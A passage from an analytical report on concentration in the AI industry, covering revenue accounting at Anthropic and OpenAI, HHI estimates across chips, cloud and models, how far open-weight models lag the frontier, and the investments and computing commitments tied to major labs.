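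Booked revenue, the amount a company records for a period, provides a check on run rates. OpenAI's was $10 billion in the third quarter. If the run rate is one month's revenue multiplied by twelve, a run rate of $70 billion would require $5.8 billion in September, leaving $4.2 billion for July and August together. A run rate of $50 billion would require $4.2 billion in September, which is plausible because OpenAI's revenue had just grown by half in a quarter.

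Even an accurate run rate can overstate a company's revenue for the year. OpenAI expected to book about $35 billion in 2026, half of its year-end target for annualised revenue, according to Bloomberg reporting relayed in *万亿估值背后的“数字口径游戏”* (董, 2026). Anthropic's 2025 revenue of $4.6 billion was likewise about half of the $9 billion run rate it had announced. Both companies were growing so fast that their latest month was far above the average for the year. OpenAI booked nearly three times as much revenue as Anthropic in 2025 (PYMNTS, *Anthropic Narrows Revenue Gap With OpenAI Ahead of Its IPO*, 2026), but comparing OpenAI's booked revenue with Anthropic's run rate would have shown a lead of only about three to two.

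Anthropic and OpenAI also record sales through cloud companies differently. When a customer buys Claude through Amazon, Amazon sends the bill, keeps a fee and passes the rest to Anthropic. Anthropic books the whole bill as revenue (the gross method) and treats the fee as a cost. OpenAI books only its own share of sales made through partners such as Microsoft (the net method).

The difference is large for Anthropic, which made 48% of its revenue through cloud partners in the first half of 2026. Its fees to sales partners were $2.7 billion higher than a year earlier, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft* (2026). Subtracting that increase from revenue of $16.29 billion, which NDTV Profit takes from Anthropic's share registration, leaves about $13.6 billion, a sixth less. If the same proportion held in the third quarter, Anthropic's $17 billion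 would become roughly $14 billion, still more than OpenAI's $10 billion.

This conversion is approximate, and investors who tried to make an exact one concluded that they lacked the information. It also shows only which lab received more money. Measuring concentration requires knowing how much customers spent on each lab's models, so the gross method is more suitable. For OpenAI, that would mean adding the part of partner sales that Microsoft and others keep. Anthropic very probably received more money in the third quarter, but it is unclear which lab's models customers spent more on.

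Calculating shares of revenue also requires a suitable market total. *Anthropic and OpenAI’s Share of AI Startup Revenues Rises to 89%*, published by The Information in about May 2026, covers only startups and so excludes Google, Microsoft and Meta. *Reconciling Enterprise AI Revenue* (Dubach, 2026) compares estimates of the 2025 AI market that range from $37 billion to $1.478 trillion. Dubach's own estimate of well-documented worldwide business revenue is $63 billion to $73 billion. Anthropic's 2025 revenue would be about 7% of that, and 0.3% of the largest market estimate.

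### Comparing the layers

The highest reliable market share figure is for Nvidia, a chip designer. It had 90% of the market for graphics processors, the main type of AI chip, in 2023, according to the OECD's 2026 policy brief *Artificial Intelligence markets*. That share alone adds 8,100 points to the market's HHI.

The figure is old, and it omits the chips that Google designs for itself. Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?* estimates that Google holds about 25% of all AI compute sold since 2022, three quarters of it on Google's own chips. Those chips would then make up about 19% of the world total, so Nvidia's share of all AI chips could be at most about 81%.

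Ownership of the chips is much less concentrated than their design. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024 (Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*). A trade article reposted on longform.social gives Epoch AI's estimates for each company. Combined with Google's 25% share, they imply about 17% for Microsoft, 12% for Amazon, 11% for Meta and 5% for Oracle. If no other owner is larger than Oracle, the HHI is between 1,230 and 1,380. Epoch AI relies partly on analysts' guesses about who bought Nvidia's chips, so the split between companies is less certain than the total.

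The OECD reports that three providers held 74% of the cloud services market in 2023. Their shares alone would produce an HHI of at least 1,825, the figure if all three were equal. Their more recent combined share of about two thirds lowers that minimum to 1,480, so the combined share alone no longer shows whether cloud services are above the threshold.

| Layer | Unit and date | Largest shares | HHI | Main weakness |
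|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip design | Graphics processors, 2023 | Nvidia 90% | At least 8,100 | Old; omits Google's chips |
| Compute ownership | Chips owned, end of 2025 | Top five 71% | 1,230–1,380 | Company split partly estimated |
| Cloud | All cloud services, 2023 | Top three 74% | At least 1,825 | Includes much that isn't AI |
| Compute use | Five US labs, end of 2025 | Top three 74% | About 2,220 | Omits all other users |
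| Business spending on models | US companies, 2025 | Top three 88% | 2,770–2,914 | Survey by an Anthropic investor |
| Developer traffic | Tokens on Vercel, July 2026 | Top three 68% | 1,790–2,020 | One gateway; shares change fast |
| Developer traffic | Spending on Vercel, July 2026 | Anthropic 65% | At least 4,430 | One gateway; list prices |

Consumer chatbots are missing from the table because a user count for one company can't produce an index.

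Counting suppliers would make the model layer look much less concentrated. The OECD counted 9 developers of language models in January 2024 and 47 in April 2026, but still called the market "highly oligopolistic". A developer with 0.5% of sales adds only 0.25 points to the HHI, so dozens of small entrants barely change it.

We can be fairly confident that chip design is the most concentrated of these layers, even without a current figure for Nvidia's share. Chips would score lower than business spending on models only if that share were below 54%, which is unlikely because Epoch AI finds that every large cloud company except Google relies mainly on Nvidia. Business spending on frontier models is also highly concentrated in both investor surveys, though the leader differs between them. The order of the other layers is much less certain, because a different unit or market boundary could reverse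 it.

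## Judging whether newcomers can catch up

In September 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4 was well ahead of every other model. In *Concentrating Intelligence*, Korinek and Vipra (2024) counted 16 labs that had beaten the original GPT-4 on a popular ranking by November 2024. They still argue that the market for the most capable models tends towards concentration. Both can be true because matching last year's best model costs far less than building one that surpasses today's best.

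An analyst can test the argument by comparing the cost of staying at the frontier with what firms in the market earn, measuring how long followers take to catch up, and checking which firms have entered and left.

### Why costs favour a few large firms

A developer pays for pre-training once, however many customers it has, and answering one more question usually costs less than a cent. The average cost of an answer therefore falls as the developer sells more.

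Suppose pre-training costs $130 million, the estimate Korinek and Vipra use for the compute behind Google's Gemini Ultra in 2023. If the developer earns 10 cents above its running costs on every 100,000 tokens, it has to sell 130 trillion tokens to recover that cost. A rival with the same training cost and a tenth of the sales would have to earn a dollar per 100,000 tokens. Developers also benefit from economies of scope, because one pre-trained model can write software, plan holidays and answer medical questions, which spreads the training cost over many products.

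Over about 15 years, the compute used to train leading models grew 4.1-fold a year. Spending on that compute grew more slowly, about 3.1-fold a year, because chips became cheaper. These estimates cover only the final training run, not the trial runs before it.

The starting point is uncertain too. An April 2024 draft of the same paper, then called *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, put Gemini's cost at $630 million, three quarters of it for compute. The compute portion alone is more than three times the later figure for compute. Korinek and Vipra write that simple extrapolation could lead to trillion-dollar models by the end of the decade. The trend passes $1 trillion in 2030 if it starts from the draft's figure, but if it starts from $130 million in 2023, it reaches only about $350 billion in 2030 and passes $1 trillion in 2031.

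Skilled staff and data are also scarce. Researchers prefer employers with plenty of compute, and training new researchers takes years, so an entrant usually has to pay a premium to hire people away from the leaders. Good public text is running out, and 79% of American news sites in one sample blocked OpenAI's data-collecting software. Google and Meta can train models on material from their own platforms. Developers can generate artificial training data instead, but this takes compute, which again favours firms with plenty of it.

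The most serious risk in the argument is that the market tips, meaning that one firm's lead keeps attracting more customers until it has most of them. In search and social networking, firms entered and lost heavily for years before a few survivors began to earn large profits. Social networks tip partly because users benefit when others join, but a ChatGPT user gains little from new users. User data helps a developer improve its models, but Korinek and Vipra don't consider it the main source of quality. They also cite the economist Joshua Gans, who showed that lagging firms can benefit if extra data loses its value quickly enough.

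Korinek and Vipra add a cause specific to AI. A lab with the best model can use it to write software and do research for the next one, and so pull further ahead. The effect would be strongest if the lab kept that model to itself.

The first version of *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, from 2023, described a tendency towards natural monopoly, a market that one firm can supply more cheaply than several. After a year of rapid entry by new firms, its authors softened the claim, writing only that economies of scale "may create a tendency towards greater market concentration". They said it was unclear whether investment needs or expected profits would grow faster.

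### How many firms a market can support

A simple model shows why that comparison matters. Suppose n equal firms share annual revenue R and keep a margin m after running costs. Each must spend F a year to stay at the frontier. A firm covers its costs if

mR/n ≥ F

so the market supports the largest whole number of firms that doesn't exceed mR/F. The figures in this illustration are invented.

| Revenue (R) | Margin (m) | Frontier cost per firm (F) | Firms supported |
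|---|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | 50% | $10 billion | 5 |
| $100 billion | 50% | $25 billion | 2 |
| $200 billion | 50% | $25 billion | 4 |

The margin is fixed in the model, but competition usually lowers it. If a price war cut the margin in the first row to 30%, the market would support three firms instead of five. The frontier cost isn't fixed either, because firms choose how much to spend. If revenue doubled to $200 billion and the rivals doubled their spending to $50 billion each in response, the market would still support only two firms.

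Other omissions make the model's estimate of the number of firms too low. Followers can copy a method for less than it cost to discover. Meta can fund its AI models from advertising income, and investors can cover a lab's losses for years, as they were still doing at OpenAI in late 2026.

The available figures suggest that revenue has recently kept pace with costs. OpenAI and Anthropic together had at most about $18 billion in revenue in 2025. For 2026, OpenAI expected $35 billion, and Anthropic took in about $33 billion in the first nine months. Even without Anthropic's last quarter, the combined 2026 figure is 3.7 times the 2025 total, while training costs have grown 3.1-fold a year over the long run. The two companies account for partner sales differently, so the combined figures are rough, and current training costs are not public.

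Capital spending grew more slowly. The five largest American technology firms spent $400 billion in 2025, and a forecast cited by the OECD put their 2026 spending at $660 billion, an increase of 65%. Much of this pays for running models, serving cloud customers and other business, so it is a poor measure of training costs. It does show the scale of spending a newcomer would have to compete with if it wanted to own its data centres instead of renting them.

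### The case for lasting competition

The best argument against Korinek and Vipra's worry is that a lead in AI loses its value before the leader can exploit it. The OECD estimates that the price of language models, adjusted for quality, fell by nearly 80% between January 2024 and April 2026, equivalent to halving every year. Over about three years, the number of developers offering the best performance available at some price rose from two to eight, including new specialist firms as well as technology giants. A developer typically kept its place in that group for only a few months.

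The compute needed to reach a given capability also falls over time. In Epoch AI's table, the first GPT-4 scores 126 on the ECI and took an estimated 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations to train. DeepSeek-V3 appeared 21 months later and scored 133 with less than a sixth of the compute. Better methods don't protect a lab's lead for long because they spread quickly. Followers can read published research, hire staff from the leaders, and train their models on a stronger model's answers, a technique known as distillation.

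Falling prices don't by themselves show that newcomers can catch up, because a price war can be a sign of lasting competition or the stage before a shake-out. Korinek and Vipra compare the 2024 market to Bertrand competition, in which firms with interchangeable products undercut one another until prices barely cover running costs. Customers benefit, but the firms have nothing left over to pay for the next training run.

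The price per token can also fall without making a finished job cheaper, because AI agents use many more tokens than chatbots. If a job takes five times as many tokens, an 80% cut in the price per token leaves its cost unchanged.

### What DeepSeek's low costs showed

DeepSeek's models popularized the argument that newcomers can enter frontier AI development cheaply. In its technical report on V3, published in December 2024, the Chinese developer put the cost of the training run at $5.6 million, based on 2.8 million hours on Nvidia H800 chips at $2 an hour. That figure is plausible for the run alone, since Epoch AI's compute estimate for V3 implies that each chip ran at about a third of its rated speed in standard 16-bit arithmetic, a realistic rate for a large run. However, DeepSeek excluded earlier research and experiments, and a rental price for one run also leaves out salaries and the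 cost of building a cluster, so a new company could not have repeated the project with $5.6 million.

In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a model trained to reason through problems before answering. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, an index of its research, describes R1 as rivalling OpenAI's o1 at a thirtieth of the cost. On 27 January Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value as investors worried that developers would need fewer chips.

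The large firms' spending that year is evidence against newcomers catching up. Efficient methods are just as useful to a company with a hundred times the compute, which can apply them to a larger training run.

DeepSeek's immediate effect on the leaders' business was also limited. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, August 2026) claimed that nobody had used R1 for economically valuable work. That is surely an exaggeration, but the paper's comparison of R1 with GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3, both released in 2026, is useful. Cloutier and colleagues considered the newer models capable of many of the coding and agent tasks behind Anthropic's growth. By this account, the commercial challenge came about a year and a half after the stock-market shock.

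### Measuring how long followers take

Most estimates of catching up compare open-weight models with the best closed ones. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model available and found the last date on which the overall leader had not been significantly better. The average gap between the two dates was four months.

The test is lenient, because an open model counts as having caught up if it beats the older leader in only 5% of recalculations from resampled benchmark scores. If the open model's estimated score has to be strictly higher than the leader's, the average lag rises to six months.

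The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, measured hacking skills directly in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026). It gave models 70 short tasks, such as finding flaws in software, and a simulated attack on a company network with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Zhipu's GLM-5.2 matched a four-month-old closed model on the short tasks, but on the long attack it only matched one that was nearly seven months old. AISI treats the second result as weaker evidence because it has few such simulations.

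The table also includes an average for earlier years, a figure from AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, and a calculation from *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026).

| Test | Models and period | Lag in months | Estimate by |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECI | Best open models, January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 | Epoch AI |
| Outside data | Open models, around the end of 2025 | 4–8 | AISI |
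| ECI | Best open models, January to May 2026 | 4, or 6 on the strict test | Epoch AI |
| Intelligence Index | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | 3.4 | yaroslavvb |
| Short hacking tasks | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | 4 | AISI |
| Long simulated attack | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | Just under 7 | AISI |
| Cyber version of the ECI | GLM-5.3, October 2026 | 6–7 | Epoch AI |

GLM-5.2's lag ranges from 3.4 to seven months depending on the test, so a change of a month or two between studies is weak evidence of a trend. AISI did find that the lag on its own hacking tests had narrowed from the six-to-ten-month range it held for most of 2025. But GLM-5.2 had only matched models from February 2026 or earlier. In April 2026, two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, brought some of the largest jumps AISI had ever recorded, and AISI warns that its result doesn't predict whether open models will repeat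 them.

Headline benchmarks probably make followers look closer to the leaders than they are. Epoch AI notes that open models tend to do worse on private tests, plausibly because their developers tune them more aggressively to public ones. It also notes that leading labs sometimes hold back their best models. *How far behind are open models?*, a comparison on LessWrong, found that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. However, testers often run open models through outside hosting companies, which may run them badly and make the gap look larger than it is.

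How close Kimi K3 comes to the best American models depends heavily on the test. In July 2026 it rivalled Anthropic's and OpenAI's best models on key benchmarks, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). In offensive hacking tests run by AISI and its American counterpart, however, Kimi K3 trailed the leading American models by a wide margin, though it beat GLM-5.2 (The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*). Six months is a fairer summary of the lag than four.

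### Who has entered and who has left

The lag measures imitation, which both established and new companies can do. Following a group of firms over time helps show whether newcomers can join the leading developers. The April 2024 draft of *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* listed seven leading developers, ranked by one benchmark. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Alibaba were still at the frontier in 2026. Mistral had fallen far behind, Microsoft had hired most of Inflection's staff, and the Chinese developer 01.AI was no longer near the top.

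Meta, xAI, Moonshot and Zhipu replaced them, so the frontier had eight developers in 2026, one more than on the 2024 list. Those counts show no sign of shrinking, although they come from different tests.

How the replacements got in suggests that the frontier is open mainly to newcomers with a lot of money. Elon Musk founded xAI in March 2023, and within 17 months it had a model in the top three. Korinek and Vipra say this shows how open the frontier is to "someone willing to spend the requisite amounts", but few people can spend that much. Meta had its own profits to spend, and Moonshot had Alibaba and Tencent among its investors. xAI now belongs to SpaceX, so its entry did not add a lasting independent lab.

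None of the eight frontier developers was founded after 2023. Three years is a short period to judge from, but if barriers to entry were low, at least one newer firm should have reached the frontier by now.

Korinek and Vipra think rising costs played an important part in the 2024 deals that absorbed the staff of Inflection, Adept and Character.AI. The timing fits, though a weak product or a generous offer could also explain a deal. The record of exits is also incomplete, because a company that stops training large models can keep selling software built on another company's models without announcing the change.

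### Why a short lag can leave revenue concentrated

Capability changes a lot in four months. The average gap in Epoch AI's 2026 study was eight points, similar to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. A cheap alternative that arrives months later doesn't help a customer who now needs a task done that only the newer model can do. In the view of Interconnects, a newsletter on AI research, the best closed models keep making more valuable tasks possible, and open models then make the known ones much cheaper. The leaders lose existing business to cheaper rivals and replace it with new business at high prices.

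Low prices also keep a follower's revenue small. On Vercel's gateway, for example, even a large share of the tokens brought in little money. At the developers' advertised prices, AISI calculated a cost of $12.50 per task for Claude Opus 4.5 and $0.28 for DeepSeek V4-Pro on tasks that both models solved every time. Mozilla's technology chief, whose organisation promotes open-source software, told Axios that cheaper models can cost up to 50 times less for routine work. Developers of open-weight models may earn nothing when another company runs their model for its own customers.

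Followers can survive on small revenues because they spend less. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Zhipu combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). The hypothetical $100 billion market has room for two leaders that each spend $20 billion to stay at the frontier and earn a 50% margin. A follower that spends $2 billion and earns a 20% margin breaks even on $10 billion of sales. The leaders then share the other $90 billion and earn $22.5 billion each, which still covers the $20 billion each spends.

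High shares and a short lag therefore imply a limited kind of market power. A leader that raises the price of a capability it has offered for six months will lose customers to cheaper models. It has much more freedom to set the price of a capability that nobody else offers yet.

### Observations that would separate the two views

The April 2024 draft predicted a two-tier market, with some market power for the leading firms and strong competition behind them. That fits the evidence of late 2026 better than a single winner or a market that anyone can enter. The draft was less accurate about which firms would lead, since it expressed doubt that anyone would catch OpenAI and Google.

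The leaders' profits after training costs would be the best evidence. If the market is tipping toward one firm, that firm should be able to raise prices on its newest models, or stop cutting them, and keep a growing margin even after paying for the next model. The margin should stay thin if rivals remain a serious threat. If every lab is losing money, some will probably drop out once investors lose patience, and those with profitable parent companies would be most likely to survive.

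If followers stayed more than a year behind the leader on private tests over several releases, that would be strong evidence that the leader was pulling away. A wider gap in a single quarter would not be, because the lag always grows between a follower's releases. The tests would also have to account for models that labs use internally but don't sell. Otherwise, a lab could benefit for months from using unreleased models to do research while public scores showed a close race.

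If revenue grew more slowly than training costs for two or three years, the market could support fewer firms, and some of the eight frontier developers would probably exit. The best evidence that newcomers can catch up would be a firm founded after 2023 that reached the frontier without a billionaire founder or a platform company behind it.

The supply of open-weight models also needs watching, because much of the pressure on prices depends on a few companies' willingness to release their weights. Alibaba and Meta both released open weights in 2025, but Epoch AI lists Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Plus and Meta's Muse Spark, both from spring 2026, as available only through an API. If Moonshot, Zhipu and DeepSeek did the same, open-weight models would fall further behind the frontier even if those companies stayed as close to it as before.

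## Tracing investments and the computing purchases tied to them

Anthropic had raised $141.1 billion from investors by 30 September 2026, according to CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre*. By 10 November it had promised to spend about $900.9 billion, nearly all of it on computing, as IBTimes UK's *'Misanthropic and Evil'* reports. Several of the companies that will receive this money are also investors in Anthropic.

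Two ledgers keep investments separate from computing purchases. The first has a row for each investor and records the instrument (shares, convertible notes or a loan), the cash paid, the amount promised but not yet paid, the conditions for paying it, the investor's current stake and its stake after all conversions. The second records what the lab has agreed to buy, from whom, until when, and whether it can cancel.

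Records of these investments have to separate planned funding from cash paid. In September 2025, Nvidia and OpenAI announced a letter of intent under which Nvidia would invest up to $100 billion as OpenAI installed Nvidia's chips. Nvidia had paid none of it by the end of 2025, so an analyst who had recorded the $100 billion as cash would have overstated the investment by the full amount. The plan never became a binding contract, and in February 2026 Nvidia agreed to invest $30 billion.

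### Anthropic's backers

Amazon has paid Anthropic $13 billion: $4 billion in 2023, $4 billion in 2024 and $5 billion in April 2026. It lent the first $8 billion through convertible notes, which the holder can exchange for shares. According to Fortune (2026), Amazon had exchanged some of the notes for preferred stock by early 2026. This probably explains why only $6.2 billion of notes remained at the end of September.

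The amount Amazon still has to pay is easy to double-count. NDTV Profit lists an option to invest another $20 billion and up to $15 billion of financing in $5 billion instalments that depend on computing-capacity milestones, which together would total $35 billion. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by capefearadvisors, takes two items from Amazon's quarterly report, a credit facility that opens as Amazon delivers compute and an option to invest up to $5 billion. If the facility is the $15 billion, these two items add up to the $20 billion that Amazon announced in April.

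Bloomberg Government's *Amazon to Invest an Additional $5 Billion in Anthropic* (2026) reports that the April investment valued Anthropic at $350 billion before the new money, while other investors were offering valuations of more than $800 billion. Amazon paid the same price as investors in February, when Anthropic raised $30 billion at a valuation of $380 billion including the new money. In the same deal with Amazon, Anthropic agreed to buy more than $100 billion of computing over ten years, according to Axios' *Anthropic bites back in the compute wars with Amazon partnership* (2026). The low share price may have been part of what Anthropic gave in exchange for the capacity.

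Infobae dates a $10 billion investment by Google to 2024 and reports a promise of up to $30 billion more. But according to a list of investors published in October 2026 by KSL, an American news site, Google announced the $10 billion in April 2026 as the first part of a commitment of up to $40 billion. The later date is probably right, since Infobae's two amounts add up to that commitment. Google also invested $2 billion in 2023 and bought $10 billion of shares alongside the November offering, so it has paid about $22 billion in total.

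The amount Google still owes is less clear. Infobae's figures imply that $20 billion remains. NDTV Profit reports that the November purchase used as much as half of a $20 billion facility for convertible notes, which would leave at least $10 billion.

On 18 November 2025, Microsoft promised to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic and Nvidia promised up to $10 billion, while Anthropic committed to buy $30 billion of services from Azure, Microsoft's cloud. AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* notes that Anthropic's February 2026 funding round included only "a portion" of the money the two companies had promised.

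| Investor | Instrument | Paid by late November 2026 | Still promised | Stake projected at the offering | Stake if existing notes convert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Notes and non-voting shares | $13 billion | Up to $20 billion, mostly tied to compute milestones | 14.7% | 23.8% |
| Google | Notes and non-voting shares | About $22 billion | $10–20 billion | 13.7% | Not reported; capped at 14.99% |
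| Nvidia | Shares | $10 billion, plus part of its 2025 promise | Rest of the 2025 promise | At least 0.9% | Not reported |
| Microsoft | Shares | Part of its 2025 promise, plus a purchase at the offering | Rest of the 2025 promise | Not reported | Not reported |

### Why Amazon's stake has three percentages

According to October reports on Anthropic's share registration, Amazon's stake was capped at 12%. An amended filing in November projected a stake of 14.7% after the offering, and 23.8% if every note converted. All three figures can be right because they are not all calculated from the same number of shares.

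Asianet Newsable reports that full conversion would give Amazon about 3.48 billion shares. Converting a note creates new shares, so Amazon's holding and the company's total both grow. Let *a* be Amazon's shares at the offering, *N* all the shares outstanding at that point, and *x* the new shares from the remaining notes. Then

a / N = 14.7%

(a + x) / (N + x) = 23.8%, where a + x = 3.48 billion

There were about 1.92 billion shares at the offering, with another 1.56 billion still to come from the notes, and 13.06 billion outstanding. A common mistake is to divide the combined 3.48 billion by the 13.06 billion outstanding, which excludes the shares still to come from the notes and gives 26.6%.

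The cap probably includes shares that employees have not yet received. Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic IPO Prices At $83, Raises A Record $107 Billion* (2026), a weak source because it is a reposted market blog, lists 1.77 billion employee options and 1.07 billion unvested share awards. Adding these to the shares outstanding gives 15.9 billion. Twelve per cent of that is 1.91 billion shares, or 14.6% of the shares outstanding, which is almost exactly the projected stake. This match is good evidence that the cap includes them, but only the definition in Amazon's investment agreement can confirm it.

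On this reading, Amazon stayed within its cap. According to the amended filing, Amazon "has elected not to waive" the limit, so it kept the remaining notes instead of converting them. Amazon's current ownership of Anthropic is therefore 14.7%, though 23.8% is the better measure of how much it gains if Anthropic does well. Neither figure includes any shares Amazon might receive for the $20 billion it has not yet invested.

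The notes are worth far more than Amazon lent. They convert at about $2.09 or $5.05 a share, depending on the year, and Anthropic sold shares to the public at $83, so each dollar lent at the lower price became almost $40 of stock. At the offering price, Amazon's 1.92 billion shares were worth about $159 billion, and all 3.48 billion would have been worth $289 billion. Anthropic's books list the notes at $6.2 billion, and using that figure would miss most of the value of Amazon's stake.

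Amazon and Google both hold non-voting Class N stock, which Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes as mainly for "strategic business partners". The stock generally becomes ordinary voting stock when the holder sells it to an unaffiliated buyer.

### The November share offering

Anthropic priced 980 million shares at $83 each on 18 November and closed the offering two days later at 1.127 billion shares, because the banks running the sale had used their option to buy 147 million more (Anthropic, 2026). The sale raised $93.5 billion. About $2 billion went to the seven co-founders, who sold some of their own shares, and Anthropic received the other $91.6 billion before fees.

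Seven technology companies bought another $26 billion of Anthropic shares at the same price in a private placement. Google and Nvidia took $10 billion each, according to Sostav's *Amazon и Google получат почти 30% Anthropic после IPO*, and AMD, Broadcom, Micron, Microsoft and an arm of TSMC shared the remaining $6 billion. All seven sell chips, memory, chip manufacturing or cloud services. They supplied 22% of the $117.6 billion Anthropic raised.

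Reports of the amount raised range from $81 billion to almost $120 billion, depending on what they include. The lowest figure covers only the 980 million shares. The often-quoted $107 billion adds the private placement, and the highest figure also includes the banks' extra shares.

The larger offering diluted Amazon's and Google's stakes slightly, because Anthropic sold about 300 million more new shares than the projections had included. If neither company converted more notes in response, Amazon ended up with about 14.4% of Anthropic and Google with about 13.3%.

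EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026) explains that if Google's full $10 billion purchase would have taken it past its ownership threshold, Google would have received fewer shares and put the rest of the money into a note. This kind of cap limits the shares an investor holds on a given day, but not how much the investor can lend.

### OpenAI, xAI and Mistral

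Microsoft was OpenAI's largest outside shareholder at the end of 2025. When OpenAI reorganised that October, the two companies put Microsoft's stake at about 27%, counting all convertible interests. Microsoft said in its quarterly report that it had paid $11.6 billion of the $13 billion it had promised. SoftBank, the Japanese technology investor, held about 11% at the end of the year.

In February 2026 OpenAI announced $110 billion of new investment at a valuation of $730 billion before the new money. Amazon promised the most, $50 billion, but only $15 billion was due at first, and the rest depended on conditions. The stakes in the table are estimates based on OpenAI issuing no other shares, so the true figures are probably a little lower.

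| Investor in OpenAI | Stake, end of 2025 | Promised in February 2026 | Estimated stake after full payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | About 27% | None announced | About 23% |
| SoftBank | About 11% | $30 billion | About 13% |
| Amazon | None | $50 billion, of which $35 billion conditional | About 6% (under 2% on the first $15 billion) |
| Nvidia | Small | $30 billion | About 4% |

xAI no longer has outside investors of its own. SpaceX bought it in February 2026 by exchanging shares, so the backers of xAI's earlier rounds, among them Nvidia, now hold stock in the parent. SpaceX's own share offering in June raised $75 billion, or $86.2 billion with the banks' extra shares. The lab now competes inside SpaceX with rockets and satellites for that money.

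Mistral, which is no longer near the frontier, raised €1.7 billion in September 2025 at a valuation of €11.7 billion. ASML, the Dutch maker of chip-making machines, supplied €1.3 billion of it for a stake of about 11%. ASML doesn't sell computing to Mistral, so little of that money can return directly to ASML as sales. Nvidia, a smaller investor, does sell chips to Mistral.

### What Anthropic has agreed to buy

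Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026) reports that Anthropic had $54.6 billion of non-cancelable computing commitments at the end of 2025. Its long-term commitments had passed $417 billion by early 2026. The totals published in the autumn were higher, and they differ mostly because they cover different contracts.

UA.News' *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity* counts the $417 billion plus $125–150 billion of capacity that Anthropic had reserved for 2028–2031. Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing* adds up the contracts with seven named suppliers, which total about $637 billion. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) gives $895.4 billion from the amendment of 2 November, which includes leases and contracts signed after September. The $900.9 billion total comes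 from an update eight days later.

Anthropic's total of $895.4 billion in commitments excludes a further $150–175 billion of possible payments under arrangements with no fixed dollar amount, according to National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1*. Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026) reports that $213.8 billion of the total is subject to conditions or termination rights. That leaves about $680 billion in firm commitments, with some payments running to 2045.

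The largest contracts differ a great deal in how firmly they bind Anthropic.

| Supplier | Reported amount | Ends | Can Anthropic cancel? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | $121.3 billion | 2033 | Not reported |
| SpaceX | Up to $120.5 billion | 2029 | Yes, on 90 days' notice from early 2027 |
| Amazon | At least $110 billion | April 2036 | Only after a material breach by Amazon |
| Microsoft | $30 billion announced in 2025; later reports give $49 billion | Not reported | Not reported |

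Amazon's contract commits Anthropic to pay for $110 billion of services, even if it uses less. The SpaceX figure is a maximum, because Anthropic can cancel those agreements. Anthropic will pay SpaceX about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity is running, which it expected in December 2026, but the periods in which it cannot cancel end in January and March 2027. If it gave notice as soon as it could, it would pay at most about $22 billion from December until the last agreement ended around June.

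The end dates also change the ranking. Spread evenly over its term, Amazon's contract comes to about $11 billion a year, compared with roughly $17 billion for Google's and $37 billion for SpaceX's. SpaceX may therefore receive the most money from Anthropic in 2027, though the two had no public deal before May 2026.

Some reports of the filing add another $150 billion for Google. With that sum and $49 billion for Microsoft, the four suppliers have an HHI of about 3,400. The $150 billion is doubtful because it may be for the capacity that Anthropic has not firmly committed to buy. Without it, the HHI falls to about 2,700. Kahawatungu's total also covers Broadcom and two smaller cloud companies, Nscale and Lambda. Including them gives an HHI between about 1,500 and 2,650, depending on how much each receives and whether the total contains the $150 billion. Anthropic's supply is concentrated by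 most of these estimates, but at least three companies have large shares of it, and none has half of the firm commitments.

### Setting the commitments against revenue

Of the $895.4 billion, Anthropic has to pay $69.8 billion in the twelve months from the end of September 2026 and $447.5 billion by the end of 2030. Its revenue in the third quarter was $16.96 billion, or $67.8 billion at an annual rate. If sales stopped growing, the first year's payments would slightly exceed its revenue.

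Anthropic's revenue run rate reached $81 billion at the end of October, up $10 billion from a month earlier, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic prices blockbuster IPO at US$83 a share*. Payments under its existing computing contracts average about $116 billion a year from October 2027 to the end of 2030. Computing took 57% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026. To keep computing at that share, Anthropic would need about $205 billion in revenue a year, two and a half times its October run rate.

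Anthropic also had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and unused credit lines at the end of September, according to UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments*. The share sales brought that to about $264 billion before fees, more than half of everything due by the end of 2030.

According to company announcements and press reports up to February 2026, OpenAI's main computing contracts were worth about $300 billion with Oracle, $250 billion with Microsoft, $138 billion with Amazon and $22 billion with CoreWeave, a specialist cloud company. They total $710 billion, close to the $750 billion that *Anthropic's $517B vs OpenAI's $750B Compute Race* (Parekh, 2026) gave for OpenAI's plans in September 2026. The four contracts have an HHI of about 3,400, the same as the highest estimate for Anthropic.

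At third-quarter 2026 revenue rates, those contracts equal almost 18 years of OpenAI's revenue, and Anthropic's $900.9 billion equals about 13 years of its own. Anthropic's figure is lower partly because it counts the customer's full payment as revenue when a cloud partner sells its models. OpenAI's figure is also understated, because its list of contracts is less complete.

### The route of one dollar

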